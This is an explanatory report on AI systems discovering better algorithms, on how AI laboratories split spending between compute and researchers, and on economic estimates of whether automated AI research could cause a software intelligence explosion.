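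The arcsine result suggests that fast scoring matters a lot. The agents first considered only a restricted type of program that an ordinary computer can check in seconds, and reduced the resources needed about 260-fold. They then lifted the restriction and relied on Lean, which gave a further reduction of 11 percent. But the easy gains may have come first, and the earlier method dates from 2018, so few people may have been trying to improve it.

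In the fusion simulation, the main improvement came from using the fact that no more than two electrons can occupy the same point in space. The earlier program allowed for arrangements that break this rule. The agents' program describes the electrons by position for part of the calculation so that it can use the rule. It needs 12.8 times fewer steps, though each step takes 1.42 times as many T gates, and it uses 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650. This change is much more than tuning, and a faster machine alone would not have produced it.

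The new fusion program still needs about 100 billion T gates per run, whereas the first error-corrected quantum computers will probably manage about a million operations in total. The savings also depend on the specifications. For example, the program for the light-sensitive molecule has to be correct even for states that can't occur in nature, because the earlier program was. Lean can confirm how many resources a new program needs, but not that the researchers compared it with the best alternative. They did lower two of the earlier resource estimates to reflect newer methods, which made their results look less impressive. Infobae notes that DeepMind's announcement of 23 November mentions no independent evaluation, but the code and proofs are public, so others can check them.

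Proofs can also support claims about speed that no set of test runs could establish. Shirobokov and colleagues cite two AI-written papers from October 2026 about 3-SAT, the form of SAT with at most three variables per condition. OpenAI's paper argues that 3-SAT doesn't take exponential time in the worst case, contrary to what most specialists had assumed. Anthropic's paper, which comes with a Lean formalisation, presents an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. Neither paper has been peer reviewed. Such an algorithm could still be too slow to settle P versus NP, and its overheads could make it useless in practice, as with the new method for multiplying matrices.

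### Weaknesses that tests found in 2025

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people on 40 problems from contests held by the Japanese company AtCoder. The problems include tasks such as planning delivery routes, for which nobody can compute the best answer, so contestants aim for the highest score. Every program gets the same few seconds on the same kind of processor, so contestants have to win by writing better programs.

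On a scale that usually runs from 0 to 3,500, people averaged 1,260. OpenAI's o3, the best of the main models tested without a long search, averaged 1,044. People reached 1,600 in 24 percent of cases and 2,000 in 8.5 percent, while o3 reached 1,600 on 5 percent of problems and never reached 2,000. It was 136 points behind people in contests that last about four hours and 311 points behind in those that last one or two weeks. People used that time to test and refine their programs, which o3 had little chance to do in this setting. Running o3 cost less than a dollar per problem.

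These scores are out of date. In December 2025 an agent built by Sakana AI, the company behind *ALE-Bench*, won a four-hour AtCoder contest with about 800 human entrants. One win shows that such systems can compete with the best people, but not that they are consistently better.

The *AlphaResearch* system beat the human record on two of eight mathematical problems, both about packing circles. For 26 circles, the radii in its packing totaled 2.636, compared with 2.634 for the human record and 2.635 for AlphaEvolve. It fell short on four problems, mostly by tiny margins. On the other two, it started from the human record and never improved on it, and neither did two rival search systems. Nobody knows whether those records can be beaten, so these failures may be weak evidence about the system's ability.

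It used o4-mini, a cheap model from 2025, so its results aren't a good guide to what current models can do. Yu and colleagues also tried the stronger GPT-5 on one problem. GPT-5 improved much faster at first, but o4-mini had about the same score after 200 rounds, so in that case extra rounds made up for using a weaker model.

### Making training code faster

Language models can also improve the programs that train language models. In December 2025, an automated search set a record in a training speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. Contestants had already tuned the training code heavily, so even a small gain is informative.

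Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a related task in which a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The speed-up that Anthropic's models achieved rose from about 3 times (1.6 doublings) to about 52 times (5.7 doublings) in a year.

The size of such a speed-up depends heavily on how slow the original code was. Leiserson and colleagues made a Python program for multiplying matrices 63,000 times faster without reducing the number of multiplications. A 52-fold gain on unoptimised code could likewise come entirely from known techniques, and it doesn't mean that training a large, carefully tuned model became 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative because they had the same task, and it shows that they became much better at this kind of programming.

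### A fixed budget for each problem

Companies rarely disclose how much computing a search used or how often it failed, so readers can't tell how much of a success came from a better model and how much from a bigger budget. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom separated the two by giving several models the same budget. Their test covers mathematical proofs rather than algorithms, but its results can be scored reliably, which a search requires.

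Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026) reported how five AI models performed on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online list of Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered especially difficult and interesting. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that the proof checker Lean accepted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

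The budget was fixed, so the difference in results came from the models. Astra once solved one of its two problems for $47, while each of the other models failed to solve it with a budget of $300.

A pricing error nearly doubled Astra's budget, which raised the number of problems it solved from two to three. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices yet, so Epoch's software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts therefore actually cost $545 to $572. Astra solved the third problem in the same run for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that solution out of the score.

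That third problem, which Erdős posed in 1931, is to find how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if every selection from them has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on have this property, and the largest of them is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, which Astra disproved.

Epoch then made many more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. The table combines them with the original run.

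| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems for more than $220,000, compared with two on a budget of about $20,000 in the original run. Eleven times as much money produced two and a half times as many solutions. The extra attempts weren't systematic, and some went to problems that Astra had already solved, so a better plan might have solved more problems for the same money. But the 172 failures suggest that most of the remaining problems were well beyond Astra's ability. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, eight or nine of those 172 should have succeeded.

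The test probably understates a model's mathematical ability because the model has to write its proof in Lean. When others translated an OpenAI model's 18-page proof of a different Erdős problem into Lean, it grew to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release, which used an unknown amount of computing power.

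### When computing power does the research

Turing could treat programmers and machines as separate inputs. His sixty programmers would do the thinking, and a faster machine wouldn't have shortened their fifty years by much. A search system uses computing power both to generate ideas, which is research labour, and to run the experiments that score them. A language model generates the ideas, and training it also took a great deal of computing power.

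SATLUTION and Epoch's test both used computing power, but for different purposes, so asking whether "more compute" would help is too vague. Cheaper testing would have helped SATLUTION more than cheaper idea generation, while most of the effort in Epoch's test went into finding and writing proofs.

Better models can reduce the computing power a search needs, as they did between FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, and more computing power can sometimes make up for a weaker model. Google (2026) reports that teams of agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash, from its faster and cheaper line of models, solved seven open problems by working for hours or days. Lean checked the proof of one of them, Knuth's Cycles Conjecture.

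A larger search budget cannot always make up for a weaker model. GPT-5.6 Sol and the three other unsuccessful models found no solutions with a combined budget of more than $80,000, and Astra solved none of the hardest problems in 172 attempts. In such cases, a better model may help more than any affordable increase in the search budget, even if building that model also takes more computing power.

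People still have to decide what is worth solving and make sure the score measures it. Some of this work is shifting to machines too. An AI system translated 18 of Epoch's 68 statements into Lean, and Bloom then checked that each translation matched the problem Erdős had posed.

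## Researchers and experiments inside AI laboratories

AI laboratories pay people to think of better algorithms and buy chips to test them. How they divide their spending between researchers and chips, and how that division changes when prices change, gives some evidence about which of the two limits them.

### What the laboratories buy

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About 10 percent paid for the final training runs of models it released or announced, such as GPT-4.5. The other 90 percent paid for experiments, artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

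Both figures are rough. The total comes from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last quarter. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low figures together give a cost of $130 million, and the high ones give $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

Two smaller Chinese companies disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. They had expected companies behind the frontier to experiment less, since such companies can copy what already works. Only MiniMax fits that expectation. Experiments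 account for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more during experiments than during final runs.

Staff and compute have both grown very fast. According to figures in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022, and its staff about 2.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

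Ho and Whitfill guess that a laboratory spends 59 to 75 percent of its research money on compute and the rest on people. In standard economic theory, if a firm buys its inputs in competitive markets and wastes nothing, an input's share of spending equals its output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. If compute's share is two thirds, doubling compute would raise research output by about 59 percent, and doubling the number of researchers would raise it by about 26 percent. Compute is therefore the binding constraint when the comparison is between doublings, but neither input is when the comparison is between equal amounts of money, because a firm that spends sensibly gets the same return from its last dollar on chips as from its last dollar on salaries.

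That conclusion fails if a laboratory can't buy as much of an input as it wants at the going price, which is quite likely true of both inputs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI research, and that how far compute limits such research "is not publicly established".

### How easily one input replaces the other

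Spending shares describe small changes. To know what would happen if research labour grew enormously while compute stayed the same, we need the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually put it into a formula with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here F is effective research effort, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas form.

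Suppose the weights are equal and K, L and F all start at 1. Research labour then rises 100-fold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2 (ρ = ½), research effort rises to about 30, because the square roots of 1 and 100 average 5.5, and 5.5 squared is about 30. If σ is 0.5 (ρ = −1), research effort rises to just under 2, because the reciprocals of 1 and 100 average 0.505, and 1 divided by 0.505 is just under 2. If σ is 0, research effort equals the scarcer input, so the extra labour adds nothing. The table also shows two other changes in labour.

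| Elasticity σ | 100 times the labour | Twice the labour | A tenth of the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.41 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.33 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

Whenever σ is below 1, adding labour can speed up progress only up to a ceiling. The ceiling is 2-fold when σ is 0.5, but it rises quickly as σ approaches 1. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought calculates that with ρ at −0.2 (σ of about 0.83), unlimited labour would speed up progress about 30-fold. So even if compute is a bottleneck, progress could still accelerate hugely before reaching the ceiling.

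*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that adding a great many researchers might speed up progress a lot, since having ten times fewer would probably slow it dramatically. This is weak evidence because, as the last column of the table shows, losing nine tenths of the researchers does the most damage when the elasticity is low, which is when adding researchers helps least.

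A low elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute doesn't by itself make compute the limit. If the two could hardly replace each other, the slower-growing one would eventually hold back progress. OpenAI's compute per employee has been growing by about 60 percent a year, so its staff would become the limit. Compute would be the limit only if useful experiments also kept needing more and more of it.

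### What falling chip prices reveal

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

Their method relies on changes in relative prices. A company that wants a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. How much more depends on σ:

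ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant,

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 2, the company buys 100 times as much compute per researcher, and compute takes a larger share of its budget. If σ is 1, it buys ten times as much and the shares stay the same. If σ is 0.5, it buys only about three times as much, and compute's share shrinks.

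Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that researchers and compute can easily replace each other. If labour and compute have equal weights, 100 times the labour would raise research effort about 35-fold. A laboratory with plenty of good researchers might manage with fewer experiments by designing them more carefully and testing more ideas at small scale.

But small experiments can mislead, as they did with Kaplan's rule, so experiments may have to grow along with the best models. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, using the number of experiments near the size of a frontier training run as the input. If a laboratory's research compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero,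 which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about the same behaviour because they measure the price of compute differently. Over the period, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. The price of a single operation fell steeply relative to wages, so by that measure they were spending more on compute as it got cheaper, as a firm does when one input can replace another. The price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages, because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. By that measure, the companies were spending more on compute even as it got more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

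### Why the estimates are weak

Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used for research each year. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, taking research compute to be one third of the estimated training compute of the company's published models. These figures could be far too low, because Epoch AI's breakdown implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on the rest of its research as on final training runs. A constant error wouldn't affect σ, because the constant in the equation absorbs it, but σ would be affected if the ratio changed over the years.

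The assumption damages the second estimate much more. If research compute is always one third of training compute, every company can run one third of a frontier-sized experiment every year. The data then contain no variation in the input that Whitfill and Wu were trying to study. They admit that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot.

The other data have problems too. The staff numbers include salespeople and managers, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the mix of chips is partly guesswork. When Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, they got 2.30 and about zero. Using only the years from 2020, they got 1.49 and −0.77. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case,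 but an estimate below 1, unlike one above it, means that there is a ceiling on what extra labour alone can achieve. At 0.89, with equal weights on labour and compute, 100 times the labour would raise research effort only about sevenfold.

Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The first has better data. But accounting for the size of training runs changed the answer completely, which shouldn't have happened if the first version described research correctly. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

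Much depends on how well researchers can predict large-scale results from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of the full size is informative, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. A fixed advantage of this kind doesn't affect the estimate of σ, but one that grows over time would relieve the shortage of compute. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about models as they keep getting larger, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and more research could improve the predictions.

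The largest training runs don't grow every year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. So OpenAI could afford more experiments as large as its flagship model's final training run, at least for a while.

Whitfill and Wu also assumed that AI systems did none of the research labour before 2025. That assumption is no longer reasonable for current research. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. (A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less.) When AI does the research labour, cheaper chips reduce the cost of both labour and experiments, so their relative price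 hardly changes. Whitfill and Wu's method relies on changes in that relative price, so it would have very little variation to measure.

### Two studies that start from other assumptions

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, give people a much larger role. They used a Cobb–Douglas form with an output elasticity of 0.80 for labour and 0.20 for computers, so doubling the number of researchers raises output by 74 percent, while doubling the number of computers raises it by 15 percent. The 0.80 isn't comparable to Whitfill and Wu's 2.58, which is an elasticity of substitution. The Cobb–Douglas form assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1.

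Douglas and Verstyuk gave computing power a weight of 0.20, based on US statistics showing that research and development organisations spend about 80 percent of the value they add on staff. They then compared the formula's predictions with several measures of progress over a few decades. The computing power available in the United States doubled roughly every two years, while AI papers and patents doubled every ten. With a weight of 0.20, five doublings of computing power produce one doubling of output, so the formula fits the growth in papers and patents quite well. Scores on machine-learning tests doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the formula predicts. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect this is because AI's share of all computing, which they had assumed was constant, rose in those years.

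They nevertheless conclude that hardware drove most of the progress, because computing power, despite its smaller weight, grew much faster than the number of researchers. The main source of past gains therefore differs from the input that would raise output most if doubled.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms and leaves out labour. The paper forecasts AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses this measure to track progress. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. AI would reach one-month tasks in 2033 under OpenAI's spending projections, compared with 2029 if the trend is extended.

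They say they made the assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple. They tested another part of the model by checking in two families of language models that more training compute lets models complete longer tasks at a steady rate, but that check doesn't involve researchers. The steady growth of the time horizon can't show whether the assumption is right either, because compute and staff were both growing exponentially. An appendix adds labour to the model and shows that the main equation still holds if labour and compute grow at similar rates.

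The table compares what each study implies for research output if labour rises 100-fold while compute stays fixed. The first row uses equal weights, and Ho and Whitfill's row uses their Cobb–Douglas example.

| Study | Elasticity of substitution | Weight on labour | Output after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, all compute | 2.58, estimated | one half | 35 times |
| Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | about 0, estimated | irrelevant | no change |
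| Ho and Whitfill | 1, assumed | one third | 4.6 times |
| Douglas and Verstyuk | 1, assumed | 0.80 | 40 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues | labour left out | none | no change |

Most of this disagreement comes from the assumptions. Ho and Whitfill, and Douglas and Verstyuk, both base their weights on spending, but ordinary research organisations spend most of their money on salaries, while leading AI laboratories spend most of theirs on chips. For those laboratories, one third is the better figure. The larger disagreement, between no change and 35 times, is about whether experiments have to grow with the models, which none of these studies measured.

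### Asking researchers

People inside the laboratories should know more about this than outsiders can infer from prices. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 who worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 of the 25 interviews. Participants also named people's time as a limit, along with research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying.

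In ten interviews, researchers described a choice between using scarce compute for a company's own research and selling access to its models. One former employee of a leading company argued that $100,000 of compute might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries. If that were generally true, companies should move money from salaries to chips until an extra dollar spent on either produced the same amount of work, unless they couldn't get the chips.

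The number of people who mention a problem doesn't measure how much it matters. The interviews mainly concerned risks and how to manage them, and only 25 of the 182 researchers Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part. Two earlier interview studies focused more on bottlenecks but had only eight and five participants.

Cunningham and colleagues propose a more direct survey. Research managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Their answers would show which input they consider more valuable now, but would be much less useful for estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises output by 46 percent if σ is 2 and by 33 percent if σ is 0.5, and no manager can guess precisely enough to distinguish the two. The two cases differ greatly only for changes far larger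 than any manager has experienced.

### Randomised tests

A randomised experiment would avoid guesswork and the problem that successful companies tend to acquire more people and more chips at the same time. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Whitfill and Wu also planned randomised trials. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a trial among the data they wanted, and noted that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI agents as the researchers, so the experimenters could vary labour as easily as compute. The results might not apply to people, who may be better or worse than AI agents at choosing experiments.

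Small trials would also miss the most important case, which is whether ideas that work in small models still work in the largest ones. Testing that requires training a model at that size, which only a handful of companies can afford. Ho and Whitfill also suggest checking whether past discoveries came mostly from the laboratories with the most compute or from the same few researchers wherever they worked. That comparison would be hard to interpret if the best researchers move to the laboratories with the most chips, so the most informative cases would be researchers who moved to laboratories with fewer.

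## What the answer implies for AI that improves its own algorithms

If a shortage of human problem-solving has limited progress in algorithms, AI systems that learn to do everything people in AI laboratories do to find better ones could make that progress very rapid. The mathematician I. J. Good made this forecast in 1965, in a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote. He wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

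The same premise also supports the opposite forecast. People may be slow to find better algorithms because they are hard to find. If so, an AI would face the same difficulty, and each improvement it made to itself would be harder to find than the last.

Matrix multiplication offers an example of each. An AI model found the method with exponent 9/4 that specialists had missed for decades, but if its later proof is right, no problem-solver can lower the exponent further. So although human ability is the limit today, we can't infer from that how far a better problem-solver would get. Its progress would depend on whether its ability grows faster than the problems get harder.

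### The view from commercial software

The forum post *inverse relationship between belief in foom and years worked* suggests that experience makes people doubt the first forecast. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself to far beyond human level very quickly.) Its chart compares people's views on foom with their years in the software industry. The author included people whose views and careers were both easy to identify, and one reader compared the result to a poll of 16 neuroscientists out of thousands. Even a proper sample would be hard to interpret, because long experience might teach people how hard software is or just accustom them to its usual pace, and people who expect foom may avoid ordinary software jobs.

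The reasons programmers give are more useful than the chart. Software has always helped improve software, since programmers apply almost every new tool to their own work first. Yet programming hasn't become easy, because customers ask for more complicated programs as soon as new tools make them possible. An AI near human level would also start with less of an advantage than people imagine, because human programmers would already be using most of the tools that went into it.

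Difficulty can also grow quickly. Suppose an AI starts with an IQ of 100 and needs a day to add the first point. If every point takes a day, it reaches 200 in just over three months. If each point takes 5 percent longer than the last, it needs about seven years.

These are good reasons to doubt that an explosion would follow automatically. But if programmers used better tools to write more ambitious programs, the tools worked, and the fact that programming is still hard doesn't show that progress was slow. Earlier tools also left part of the job to people, whose speed limited progress. And the IQ example leaves out the feedback, because a cleverer AI should solve a problem of the same difficulty faster.

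### When one improvement pays for the next

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, combine both effects in one example. They imagine a company that has automated all its AI research and gets no more chips. At first its chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

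| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, case A | Months, case A | Papers needed, case B | Months, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In case A, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as much work as the last, but the number of researchers only doubles, so each doubling takes 50 percent longer. In case B, the work grows by only half each time, so each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. If case B continued forever, all the remaining doublings would fit into eight months and efficiency would become infinite, but real software would reach some physical limit first.

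The dividing line is where each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice as much work as the one before. At that point the returns to research equal 1, so doubling the total effort doubles efficiency. The returns are about 0.63 in case A and about 1.7 in case B. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so the programmers' observation that software gets harder doesn't settle the question. They would have to show that the work more than doubles each time.

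Progress below the threshold can still be fast for a while. With returns of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, but software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. With returns of 3 and the same first doubling, the second doubling takes 19 days, the third 12 and the fourth less than 8.

### Estimates on both sides of 1

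Some of the evidence comes from the fields described earlier. Erdil and colleagues estimated returns of 0.83 for Stockfish and, from much weaker data, 3.5 for SAT solvers. Eth and Davidson add estimates, based on similar methods, of 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, and 1.6 for reducing the data a program needs to learn by trial and error. They consider the image recognition estimate the most relevant, and its range is 0.8 to 2.4.

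Eth and Davidson also estimate the returns for algorithms in general. Thompson and Sherry's median algorithm family improved by 28 percent a year on very large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by roughly 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of about 4. This estimate deserves very little weight, as Eth and Davidson partly acknowledge. Using Thompson and Sherry's median for problems with a million items would give about 2, and using their median for a thousand items would give just under 1. Also, most programmers don't work on new algorithms.

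Eth and Davidson's best guess for the returns in AI is between 1 and 4. They set it above most of the measured values because the measurements miss gains from post-training and entirely new abilities, each of which might double the returns. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power grew during the period the estimates cover but would stay fixed in their scenario. The threshold, 1, is the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale.

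Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. It estimates a chance of about 60 percent that progress would keep accelerating. This estimate follows from the range, so it isn't additional evidence. If the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, there is a 58 percent chance that the value is above 1.

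The paper mainly adds an estimate of how large the acceleration might be. Davidson and Houlden assume that each researcher is replaced by 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a person. They guess that this 900-fold increase in labour would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, and that software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient before reaching its limits. In their simulations, more than three years of AI progress fit into one year about 60 percent of the time, and more than ten years about 20 percent of the time. They don't put much faith in the exact numbers, and the distance to the limits is the most speculative input. Their model also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 1, so a shortage of experiments can slow progress but not cap it.

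### Whether fixed computing power would stop it

Many critics reject that last assumption because AI researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and experiments need chips. Better researchers can waste fewer experiments, but once they plan every experiment as well as possible, adding more researchers doesn't help. Progress then slows because each new idea takes more experiments than the last.

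An Epoch AI post estimated this limit using the CES formula from the previous section and an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If researchers and chips have equal weights and an elasticity no higher than this, an unlimited supply of highly capable AI researchers would speed up progress at most sixfold. Elasticity estimates from across the economy imply ceilings between 2-fold and 100-fold.

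In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson argues that these estimates are weak evidence about AI research. They typically come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas automation could change it a thousandfold or more. Estimates over longer periods are higher, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful, and fast AI systems might reorganise in days. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. The median guess of eight AI researchers was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best employee rather than its median one.

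Davidson also questions whether the number of experiments would stay fixed. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. A critic can answer, in line with Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter. Davidson replies that the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments of that size that those chips can run has fallen for ten years. Algorithmic progress did not slow during that time, as it should have if such experiments were essential.

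Davidson's remaining argument rests on his judgement that a ceiling below tenfold is implausible, because AI researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and work at smaller scale. A little evidence supports this. According to Forethought, AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought their progress would be 40 percent slower with a tenth of the compute. This implies that doubling compute raises output by only about 17 percent, much less than the 59 percent that the laboratories' spending suggests. But the researchers were guessing about a cut nobody has experienced, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

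He concludes that the elasticity of substitution is probably between about 0.83 and 1. A bottleneck of that strength would hardly matter until research labour had grown roughly 100,000-fold. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software progress alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold within a year.

### Progress that needs larger training runs

In Epoch AI's February 2026 survey, Anson Ho points out that models of an explosion account for compute spent on experiments but ignore scale-dependent innovation, the gains that come from larger training runs. Those gains made up most of the measured progress from LSTMs to modern transformers, and they would stop if laboratories stopped enlarging their training runs, no matter how many researchers they had.

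Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the available algorithms, and suppose a model's capability is T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving A further to 1,000 adds nothing. If T then doubles to 200, part of that further improvement becomes useful, and capability rises to 40,000.

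This weakens Davidson's argument about large experiments. He infers from steady algorithmic progress that laboratories didn't need many large experiments. If much of that progress came from larger training runs, it would have looked steady even if researchers were finding few new ideas.

Ho's own estimate of the speed of progress, however, makes an explosion more likely. Several estimates of the returns assume that efficiency triples each year, and replacing that assumption with his tenfold figure would by itself roughly double them. On balance, he still considers an explosion less likely than he did before he looked into the question. He thinks new methods that greatly improve models of the current size must be hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them. But he admits that an enormous number of brilliant AI researchers might find them anyway, which leaves him with the same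 two opposite inferences. Better training data could also raise capability without larger training runs.

Ho estimates about a 15 percent chance that software will improve 100,000-fold within a year. That is within Davidson's range for nearly the same event, so the two disagree more about the arguments than about the forecast.

### How strong the feedback is now

Forecasts about full automation are hard to test before it happens. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether today's feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or compute. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates if

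r × p × q > 1.

Here r is the returns to research, p is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1 percent, and q is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. If the product rpq is 0.5, a 10 percent gain in efficiency leads to further gains of about 5 percent and then 2.5 percent, shrinking toward zero. If the product is 1.5, the further gains are about 15 percent and then 22 percent.

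Capability has no natural unit, so they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests, and treat each point as the same proportional gain. On this scale q is about 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

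To estimate the actual figure, they compare two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, nobody had shown that AI sped up engineering. By spring 2026, staff at Anthropic said that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold of 15 percent. Reaching that threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

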